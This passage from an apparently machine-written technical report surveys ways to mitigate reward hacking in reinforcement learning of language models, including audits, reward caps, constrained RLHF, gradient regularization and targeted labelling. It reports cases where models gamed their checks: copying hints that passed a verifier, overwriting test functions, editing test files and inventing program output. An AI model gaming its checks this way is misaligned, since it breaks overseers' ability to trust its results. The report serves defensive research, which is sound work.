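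The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint passed the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table gives percentages of test responses after 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, averaged over five runs.

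| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| No audits | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| All accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| One quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| All audited, without step 3 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| One quarter audited, without step 3 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run instead of 293 and lost only 2 points of accuracy. The third step helped early in training. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the third step and 65.6% without it. But the simpler correction reached about the same accuracy by the end, so most of the benefit comes from the audits.

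This was an easy case for auditing because the model had one main way to cheat, it already gave correct answers 30% of the time, and the audits were never wrong. Seventy-two audits would reveal much less if the model made hundreds of unrelated errors. In a simulation where the team could audit only a fixed subset of answers, the final error rate stayed high when that subset covered few of the errors.

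### Errors that recur across prompts

*Wrong the Same Way* offers an explanation for why training amplifies some accepted errors and suppresses others. The researchers used 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9 and allowed only the 100 two-digit strings as answers, so they could calculate the policy's exact probability for every answer at every step. The verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string for each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the total number of accepted errors constant.

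Before reinforcement learning, the share of accepted answers that were wrong averaged 0.128 across problems. It fell to 0.025 when each problem had a different wrong string and rose to 0.160 when all 64 problems had the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% with different strings and 84.0% with the same string.

The rise to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification because its standard error is 0.050 and the median run ended at 0.11, below the starting level. Other training settings gave clearer results. The table shows the change in the wrong share from its starting level. (Adam is a standard optimizer.)

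| Training | Different error on each problem | Same error on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard learning rate | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, three times that rate | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The difference arises because the problems share weights. Suppose the string "47" is equally likely on every problem, the verifier accepts it on a fraction *u* of them, and the policy's pass rate is *V*. Policy gradient methods compare each reward with the prompt's average, so "47" gets a push of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If a push on one problem affects all problems equally, the average push is

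u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

At a pass rate of 50%, training suppresses an error that passes on 25% of problems and amplifies one that passes on 80%. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, training suppresses both. If the string is more likely on some problems than others, *u* becomes the share of its probability that falls on problems where it passes, weighted by how strongly the problems affect one another.

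When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a clear difference. This supports the explanation, but the formula leaves out other effects of shared weights that were about as large. The formula predicted the right direction for only 70% of individual measurements.

The drop in accuracy under a KL penalty, described earlier, comes from the same experiment. When each problem had a different error, training without a penalty reduced the share of errors, while a penalty of β = 0.3 kept it at its starting level.

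The researchers also tested which errors a team should fix first. They started with a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each problem, one shared by all problems and one unique to that problem. Fixing the common string removes 64 accepted errors, as does fixing all the unique ones. At the standard learning rate, accuracy reached 98.7% after fixing the common string and 90.9% after fixing the unique ones. At three times that rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's average reward stayed above 0.97 in all four cases, so monitoring it would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

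Some of this gap arose because the starting policy made one kind of error more often than the other. A tabular policy, with separate parameters for each problem, still showed a gap of 6 points. If the effects add, shared weights account for about 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate, but only 2 of the 8 at the standard rate. That 2-point difference is within the margin of error.

These results come from a network with about 100,000 parameters and errors that the researchers planted. A shared error was one exact string, whereas a language model might reuse a way of cheating that looks different on each task. The paper suggests that the difference between shared and task-specific errors could explain why the studies conflict, because Zhang's test suites had different gaps for each task, while the hack in Khalifa and colleagues' study edited the test file and worked on every task.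 Nobody has yet measured this in the models from those studies.

### New labels as the policy changes

When the reward comes from a reward model, the counterpart of new audits is retraining on ratings of the current policy's responses. The earlier estimate of how much this helps follows from the reinforcement learning curve fitted by Gao and colleagues. If the policy moves a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each round covers d/k and raises the gold reward by

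(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

Multiplying by *k* gives the total:

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The *k* rounds therefore add βd ln k, which offsets part of the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extrapolation error. The α term doesn't change, so the loss from estimation noise stays the same.

Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, 1.4 in the earlier example with α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10. Going from 8 rounds to 16 therefore adds only as much as going from 1 to 2, but requires eight more retrainings instead of one.

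The assumptions that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up can't hold indefinitely, because the predicted reward would grow without limit. Sixteen rounds would give 10.9, more than the 10 points that α alone would provide, which suggests that the rounds have become too short for the curve to apply. Holding α constant also leaves out the reduction in noise that would normally come from pooling ratings across several rounds.

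Very small batches of ratings may not help either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as much distinct data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A team that splits its ratings across many rounds should therefore keep earlier ratings in the training set.

New labels help only if their source can detect the error. Rerunning a faulty verifier on new answers repeats its mistakes, and raters who can't check facts will keep rewarding the factual assistant's confident tone.

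### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

If a reward is mostly right, a team can learn a correction to it instead of starting again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this for hand-written rewards in multi-step tasks such as traffic control. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and shows people its behaviour next to that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a term to add to the original reward so that the sum agrees with people's choices.

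People's choices between behaviours don't alone determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the reward gives 10 points for blocking a motorway on-ramp and 6 for ordinary driving, but people prefer ordinary driving. Raising the reward for ordinary driving to 11 would match their choice, but blocking the ramp would still score higher than another acceptable behaviour worth 7. Lowering the reward for blocking the ramp to 5 would fix both comparisons.

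The method therefore adds two penalties to the usual preference loss. One discourages any correction when the original reward ranks a pair correctly. The other discourages changes to the preferred behaviour's reward when the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the overrated behaviour. Both penalties weaken over successive rounds in case the original reward has other kinds of error.

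On a set of reward hacking benchmarks involving control tasks rather than language tasks, the method matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing one, and it needed substantially fewer preferences. The reference policy didn't have to be good, which is an advantage over a KL penalty, but people had to be able to recognize which behaviour was better.

### Spending a limited audit budget

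For a verifier, the equivalent repair is to add a test or rule that rejects the wrong answers an audit finds. An audit for wrong answers that the verifier accepted should sample only accepted answers. A team that also suspects the verifier of rejecting correct answers needs a separate sample of rejected ones.

Part of the audit budget should go to a random sample of the current policy's answers, with new samples drawn as training continues. Every accepted answer should have some chance of being selected, or the policy could move towards errors that nobody checks. If 100 random audits find 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

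The rest of the audit can go to answers or strategies that recur across prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests starting with those whose probability falls mostly on prompts where the verifier accepts them. A team can calculate the share that falls on those prompts from the policy and the verifier, without knowing whether the answers are correct, and compare it with the pass rate. This indicates which accepted answers training may amplify, but the team still has to audit them to find out whether they are wrong. For free-form text, the team would first have to group answers that use the same strategy, a step the multiplication experiment didn't test.

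If the team audits some groups more heavily, it has to weight the results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accepted programs use the same unusual shortcut. The team audits half of these and one eighth of the other 800, for 200 audits in total, and finds 60 errors among the shortcuts and 5 among the rest. Each error in the first group represents two programs and each in the second represents eight, so the estimated total is 120 + 40 = 160 errors, or 16% of the accepted programs. The unweighted rate is 65 in 200, or 32.5%, about twice as high.

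The same weights keep the audit-based correction accurate on average, but rare audits make it vary widely. If the team audits a type of answer 1% of the time, each error it finds counts as a hundred errors, and one audit can dominate an update. Using such findings to improve the verifier is safer than applying them directly to the policy.

In this example, the team should fix the shortcut first, since one new test might remove about 120 of the estimated 160 errors. It should then draw a new random sample after further training, because the policy may have moved to an error that was rare in the first audits.

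## Bounding the reward and steering the update

Audits and new labels correct a reward's mistakes. A team can also keep the reward's ranking of responses and change how strongly training acts on it. The simplest way is to cap the reward for any one response.

### What a cap on the reward does

Suppose no response can score more than 5 points above the reference policy's average. A share *p* of responses can then raise the average reward by at most 5*p*. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, 0.1% of responses produced a 10-point gain, but with this cap they add at most 0.005 points. To gain even 1 point, the policy must give high-scoring responses at least 20% of the time. If the reference policy produces an exploit in one of every million responses, raising its share to 20% takes 2.3 nats of KL. The cap therefore rules out unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL.

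Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a smooth cap. They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, r_ref, and apply the logistic function:

shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, hence the method's name, Preference as Reward.

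An honest answer that scores 1 point above the reference response gets 0.73, and an exploit that scores 4 points above it gets 0.98, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 0.25. At β = 0.1, the optimal KL-regularized policy then multiplies the odds of the exploit over the honest answer by 12 instead of about 10¹³.

But the exploit still scores higher, because the logistic function never changes the order of two scores. Best-of-N would choose the same response with or without it. A hard cap below both scores would make them tie, and the KL optimum would then keep the two responses in their original proportions.

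The protection also depends on the KL coefficient β. A response that scores the same as the reference response gets 0.5, so no exploit can beat it by more than 0.5. At β = 0.1, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 150, so an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million stays below 0.02%. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, where the factor can approach e¹⁰⁰ and the exploit could make up nearly all of the model's responses.

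### Results of reward shaping

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the prompts. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the reference policy on AlpacaEval 2, judged by DeepSeek-V3, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
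| Unshaped | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Averaged reward model (WARM) | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The clipped reward also has limits, but it failed completely. A likely reason is that these limits rise with the policy's average score, so the policy can always earn more by raising that average.

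The unshaped reward is a weak baseline because shaping also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 initially acts like 0.02 on the original reward scale. For a response scoring 4 points above the reference, where the slope is smaller, it acts like 0.28. Part of the gain from shaping may therefore come from the stronger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 without shaping also improved the win rate.

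They attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward a partial response will eventually earn. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which makes the policy updates too large. To support this, they prove that shaping limits the variance of the critic's targets, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the limit is one million. A more informative limit is that a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, before KL penalties.

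Shaping helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of five no advantage can exceed 2, however extreme the score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with the shaped one, while the proxy reward kept rising in both runs. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%.

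Shaping barely raised the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. The reward model's predicted preference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, or a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores predicted quality poorly, and shaping weakens the incentive to reach them.

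Bounding the reward doesn't bound the whole update. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) keeps every advantage between −1 and 1, but its guarantee covers only the reward's contribution to the first gradient step on each batch. PPO's clipping is one-sided, so later steps on the same samples can still have large gradients.

Fu and colleagues argue that high scores are more open to hacking, but they don't assign the method to a Goodhart mechanism. We can infer from the algorithm that the method acts on heavy-tailed errors and on exploits with extreme scores. It does little about a modest bonus for a confident tone.

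### Stopping each reward at a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limit the average reward instead of individual scores. They train on several rewards at once and look for each one's "proxy point", the level beyond which increasing that reward lowers independently measured quality.

Their experiments used GPT-2 to write replies in everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality metrics served as the true reward. The method has three steps:

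1. Run PPO on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and record the true reward along the way.
2. Fit a surface to the true reward as a function of both proxies, and take its highest point as the pair of targets.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while its average rewards equal the targets.

In the third step, each reward's weight rises while the reward's average is below the target and falls while the average is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down.

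The second step matters because the rewards are correlated. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets found for each reward alone. The constrained policy scored higher than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and its performance degraded less when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% worsened the final result.

By the same derivation as before, the ideal solution is

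π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y))

where the λs are whatever values meet the targets. With a single reward, this is the usual KL optimum, so the target is just another way to choose β. In the earlier example of the factual assistant, a target average of 1.25 gives the row for β = 1, with 1.7% padded answers. A target of 1.85 gives the row for β = 0.5, with 21%.

The method therefore stops optimization before the total damage outweighs the gain, whichever mechanism causes the damage, but it doesn't change which responses the reward overrates. A few extreme scores can also bring the average to its target, so a team with a heavy-tailed reward would still need a cap on each response's score.

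It also needs some access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues made this less demanding by periodically measuring quality and using the results to adjust the targets during a single run, but they tested this with only two rewards and a small range of useful targets. Dai and colleagues later adapted the constrained method to a learned reward model. They replaced the smooth function that limits the weights with clipping, because the weights stayed high too long after the policy met its targets.

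### Preferring flat optima

Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for steepness:

average proxy reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient.
2. Move the weights a small distance along it and compute the gradient again, using the same responses.
3. Use the difference to estimate how quickly the gradient is changing, and subtract a multiple of this estimate from the update.

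This steers training towards flat optima, where small weight changes hardly affect the proxy reward. In the mathematics experiments, it raised update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate responses.

Their argument that flatness should make the reward more accurate has three steps. Penalizing the gradient favours optima that are flat in the weights. Under certain assumptions, a policy at such an optimum rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong about at least one response in any such pair.

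Suppose that two similar responses can differ by at most *a* in true reward, but that a share *p* of the policy's response pairs are similar and differ by more than *K* in proxy reward, where *K* is larger than *a*. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's preference loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

2p(σ(K) − σ(a))²

With a = 0.1, K = 3 and p = 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.037. Avoiding such pairs removes this source of error, but the proxy can still be wrong elsewhere.

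The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, which doesn't describe text. The assumption that the true reward changes gradually is also doubtful for factual questions, since "1869" and "1896" are nearly the same string but can earn very different rewards. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by meaning, but acknowledge that mathematics problems with one correct answer may still violate this assumption.

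The experimental evidence is stronger. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, both in percent, from the experiments described earlier.

| Task and policy size | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
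| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

The researchers tuned each method's strength separately for AlpacaFarm. When they repeated the 1.5B experiment with other reward models, gradient regularization had the largest advantage with the weaker ones, and reference resets did slightly better with the strongest. In the run with a judge at 0.5B, the gradient grew sharply as hacking began, so its length might also warn of hacking.

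On MATH, a harder set of problems, the reward was an exact rule. Gradient regularization raised the accuracy of a 1.5B model from 46.3% to 57.6%, while training without it reached 54.8%. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. It fits none of the four mechanisms in this report, because the rule scored the answers correctly and the problem was how training effort was divided between easy and hard questions.

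Ackermann and colleagues claim that steepness is linked to error. We can infer that the method should work best against exploits that depend on exact wording or formatting, such as the brackets and HTML tags that fooled their judge. They warn that the method could favour a flat optimum that is wrong. A confident tone might create one, since the reward model overrates nearly every confident answer. A policy that always gives the same response also has a gradient of zero, whether that response is good or an exploit.

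### When a small change in the reward model reverses the update

Because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, a tiny change in the reward model can reverse the direction of the update for a response near that average. Ono and colleagues assume that such reversals are a common cause of reward hacking. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization, acts on responses whose updates could easily be reversed.

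A reward model usually computes its score from a list of internal features *h* using a list of weights *w*. Up to a constant, the score is w·h, so a response's advantage is

A = w·(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. If the weights change by a vector of length τ, the advantage can change by at most τ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse its sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

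The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error that the team wants to guard against. This is the worst advantage the response could have if the weights were wrong by up to ε. With ε = 0.1, a group of four might change as follows:

| Advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.6 |
| +0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −1.00 | −0.2 |
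| −0.3 | 5 | 0.06 | −0.67 | +0.2 |
| −0.9 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.6 |

The method reverses the update for the two fragile responses instead of ignoring them, so it reinforces one that scored below average. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it. In one set of runs the share was 40%, so training pushed those responses in the opposite direction from the one the reward model indicated.

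The table compares win rates (%) with those of the single reward model from the earlier ensemble comparison. AdvPO also trains against a pessimistic reward, using uncertainty estimated from the reward model's last layer.

| Task and policy | One reward model | Behaviour-supported | AdvPO | Sign-certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
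| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The sign-certified method came first in five of the six settings and added almost no training time. The researchers chose every method's hyperparameters by the gold model's win rate, which a team wouldn't normally have. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the gains were largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. The method didn't replace the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed at a KL coefficient of 0.001 both with and without the method.

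Ono and colleagues don't place the method in the Goodhart taxonomy. Its closest match is estimation noise, because random error most easily reverses responses near the average. It also acts on some extrapolation errors, since unusual features make Δ smaller.

However, a large error can look reliable. An exploit with an advantage of 3 and a distance of 5 has a Δ of 0.6, so it keeps 83% of its advantage. It also inflates the group's average, as the padded answer did in Pan and colleagues' illustration, so training can discourage the honest answers. The method doesn't deal with such errors, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge, but capping the reward first might help.

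### Choosing which outputs to label

Envelope sampling steers the collection of labels instead of the policy update. Dandapanthula and colleagues draw a small number of outputs from a distribution called the envelope, have experts label them, and use the labels to correct the judge before optimizing the policy. The final policy is still the usual KL optimum, but for the corrected reward.

If those outputs come from the reference policy, they will rarely include an exploit. The envelope instead covers every policy that training might produce if the judge's scores were somewhat wrong. For each output, it takes the highest probability any of these policies would give it, then scales the results to sum to one.

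To calculate it, start with an output's probability *p* under the policy optimized against the uncorrected judge. Raising that output's reward by *d* multiplies its odds by exp(d/β). The method assumes that the judge's error has a standard deviation of at most *M* under this policy and a range of at most *S*. An error confined to one output has variance p(1 − p)d², so the largest allowed *d* is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S. Before scaling, the envelope is

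p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−d/β))

With β = 0.25, M = 0.1 and S = 1, an output probability of 50% rises to 69%, and one of 0.1% rises to 5.2%. The envelope reduces the ratio between the two probabilities from 500 to 13.

The envelope minimizes a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any of these policies and its probability of being drawn for labelling. The final policy falls short of the best attainable KL-penalized reward by at most

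coverage factor × variance of the remaining error / (2β)

This guarantee requires both the true reward and the corrected reward to lie within the assumed distance of the judge, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say a team usually can't verify. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the exact KL optimum.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, even when they contained invented vital signs. A language model revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. Another language model supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians.

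| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs (%) | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1.6 | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with reference samples | 19.8 | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0 | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes.

A second experiment used questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% with envelope samples but still above 33% with reference samples. The model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's answer, so the researchers could compute the envelope exactly.

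Dandapanthula and colleagues explicitly target rare outputs that the judge overrates, which this report calls exploitation. The labels could also correct for a misleading feature, such as the confident tone, if they come from people who have checked the facts.

A simpler alternative is to label outputs from the policy already optimized against the judge. But Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the envelope's extra weight on rare outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. Without that weight, the most overrated kind dominates the sample, and the next most overrated kind may go unlabelled until the policy is optimized again.

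## Choosing a combination and testing what it leaves open

Each method described so far leaves some errors in place, so a team usually needs more than one. The following procedure helps it avoid paying for two fixes that cover the same error:

1. Use the diagnostic tests to estimate how much true reward each mechanism costs.
2. Choose the cheapest fix for the most damaging one.
3. Train with that fix, then have people check the responses that still score high.
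4. For the errors that remain, add a fix that relies on different information.
5. Judge the result with an evaluation that played no part in training or tuning.

The ranking in step 1 should reflect damage, because the most frequent errors aren't always the most harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted answers close to the correct one. When they halved the accepted range by limiting it to one side of the correct answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models performed worse at the end of training.

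They also tried checkers that accepted any response containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A team can therefore check whether answers with a suspect feature are better or worse than other answers to the same prompt. A common feature that goes with worse answers is the most urgent to fix.

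Listing the information each fix uses helps with step 4. An ensemble uses its members' scores, a KL penalty uses the reference policy's probabilities, and an audit uses facts about the answer. Combining an ensemble's minimum with a disagreement penalty would use the same scores twice, and both would miss an error that all the members share.

Step 5 rules out any judge that the team used to pick a checkpoint or a penalty strength, because a team that picks the highest score is itself an optimizer and selects partly for estimation noise. Suppose 20 configurations are equally good and the judge's mean score for each has a standard error of 1 point. The one with the highest score will appear, on average, about 1.9 points better than it is.

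### Which fixes act on which errors

In the table, "theorem" means a proof under stated assumptions, "experiment" means someone measured the effect, and "inference" means the verdict follows from how the method works. "Untested" means none of the experiments described above addressed the pair.

| Fix | Estimation noise | Extrapolation error | Misleading feature | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
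| Ensemble | Reduces: independent errors average out (theorem) | Reduces: members often disagree on unfamiliar responses (experiment) | Little effect: members learn the same feature (experiment) | Reduces, unless all members share the exploit (experiment) |
| KL penalty | Little effect: the same share of each gain is real (theorem, normal noise) | Reduces in some runs but not in others (experiment) | Little effect: common features cost little KL (inference) | Reduces rare exploits, can worsen common ones (experiment) |
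| χ² penalty | Little effect: scores keep their noise (inference) | Reduces: limits the average error (theorem) | Little effect: the feature is already common (inference) | Reduces rare exploits but not common ones (theorem) |
| Ties or a separate length score | Untested | Reduces the length bonus (experiment) | Reduces, but another feature may replace it (experiment) | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Little effect: accuracy barely changes (experiment) | Can worsen if every long example is a bad one (inference) | Little effect if the labels share the error (inference) | Reduces exploits that the search finds (experiment) |
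| Capped reward | Little effect: most rankings stay the same (inference) | Reduces only extreme scores (inference) | Little effect: the bonus is usually modest (inference) | Reduces gains from extreme scores (theorem) |
| Audits and new labels | Reduces when pooled with old ratings (inference) | Reduces: covers the policy's new responses (experiment) | Reduces if auditors can check correctness (experiment) | Reduces if the sample includes the exploit (experiment) |

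Few of these experiments isolated a single mechanism, so placing their results in a column usually took some inference. The theorems depend on their assumptions. With heavy-tailed errors, for example, a KL limit may fail to bound the proxy reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds it, provided that the tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−tᵃ) for some positive *a*. Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), so a chi-squared limit also bounds the proxy reward under the same condition, but this doesn't show that the true reward improves.

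### Planting one error at a time

A team can check the table on its own task by taking a reward it trusts, adding one known error, and measuring true reward with and without each fix. For the factual assistant, a strong reward model could stand in for the true reward. The team would then train proxies on its labels after making one of these changes:

- flipping some labels at random
- removing all long answers
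- making confident answers win more often
- adding the stock phrase to a few winners

Each test needs four kinds of run. Suppose they end with these true rewards:

| Reward used in training | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| With the planted error | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The error lowers performance by 0.20 without the fix and by only 0.02 with it, so the fix works. But the fix also lowers performance by 0.05 when there is no error, which the bottom row alone wouldn't show. Testing each of the four errors, and no error, with each of the three fixes, and no fix, takes 20 kinds of run, or 60 runs with three seeds each. Testing all three fixes together adds 15 more runs.

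*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with most of this design. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They compared several interventions with two baselines, ordinary training with this loophole and ordinary training without it, using three seeds. After ordinary training with the loophole, the model exploited it in 79% of its evaluation answers, compared with about 0% after training without it. The researchers didn't run the interventions on the version without a loophole, so they couldn't measure how much each one harms performance when the reward is sound.

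Mitigations should be judged by true reward, because a fix can stop hacking by stopping useful work. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to its tests. Every intervention they tried cut hacking below 20%, but a strict instruction not to modify the tests reduced true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Removing the cheating examples from the earlier fine-tuning data gave a true reward of 78%.

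### Which planted errors did the most damage

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) offer a good model for choosing what to plant. They trained language models to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features and only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features determined the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

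The researchers corrupted one stage of this exact verifier at a time, trained a model for 150 steps against each corrupted version, and recorded the true reward throughout. The table shows how much true reward each model lost compared with training on the exact verifier. Where a cell has two numbers, they are results from two seeds.

| Corrupted verifier | Loss, first implementation | Loss, second implementation |
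|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Recall only: ignores irrelevant citations | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.23 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Noise: 15% | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.02, 0.01 |
| Noise: 5% | 0.05 | 0.02, 0.00 |
| Outcome only: checks only the stated decision | 0.16 | 0.02, 0.09 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.02 |
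| Stale: lacks one rule of the policy | 0.00, 0.03 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.01 | – |

In the first implementation, the sufficiency check and the heavier noise did the most damage. In the second, the recall-only and sufficiency checks did the most damage, and noise did much less. Extra citations carried no penalty under either check, so the models padded their explanations with them. One late example cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding.

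Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too high did more damage in both implementations, though the size of the difference is uncertain. This is a reason to prefer a strict verifier to a lenient one. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly rejected answers mostly delayed learning, while wrongly accepted ones could stop or reverse it.

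The study measures the effects of the errors but doesn't test mitigations, so it provides results only for the "without the fix" column of the design. It covers only one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and none of its corruptions is a clear case of extrapolation error.

A small loss can also mean that the model hardly trained. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every response received the same score, and in the first implementation 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. A weak policy may also fail to find the exploit. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the loss from the sufficiency check was 0.02 at first, within the margin of error, but 0.09 after longer fine-tuning had made the model better at the task. A team should therefore run its tests with a policy about as capable as the one it plans to release.

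### A combination from image generation

*GARDO* combines a KL penalty with information from other reward models, as recommended in step 4. Two auxiliary models rank the images in each batch, and training applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy ranks furthest above where the auxiliary models rank them. The method also occasionally resets the reference policy and gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

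The table compares it with a penalty on every image. One proxy checks the spelling of text in the image, and the other checks object counts, positions and colours. HPSv3 is a human preference model that had no role in training.

| Training | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Composition proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
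| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

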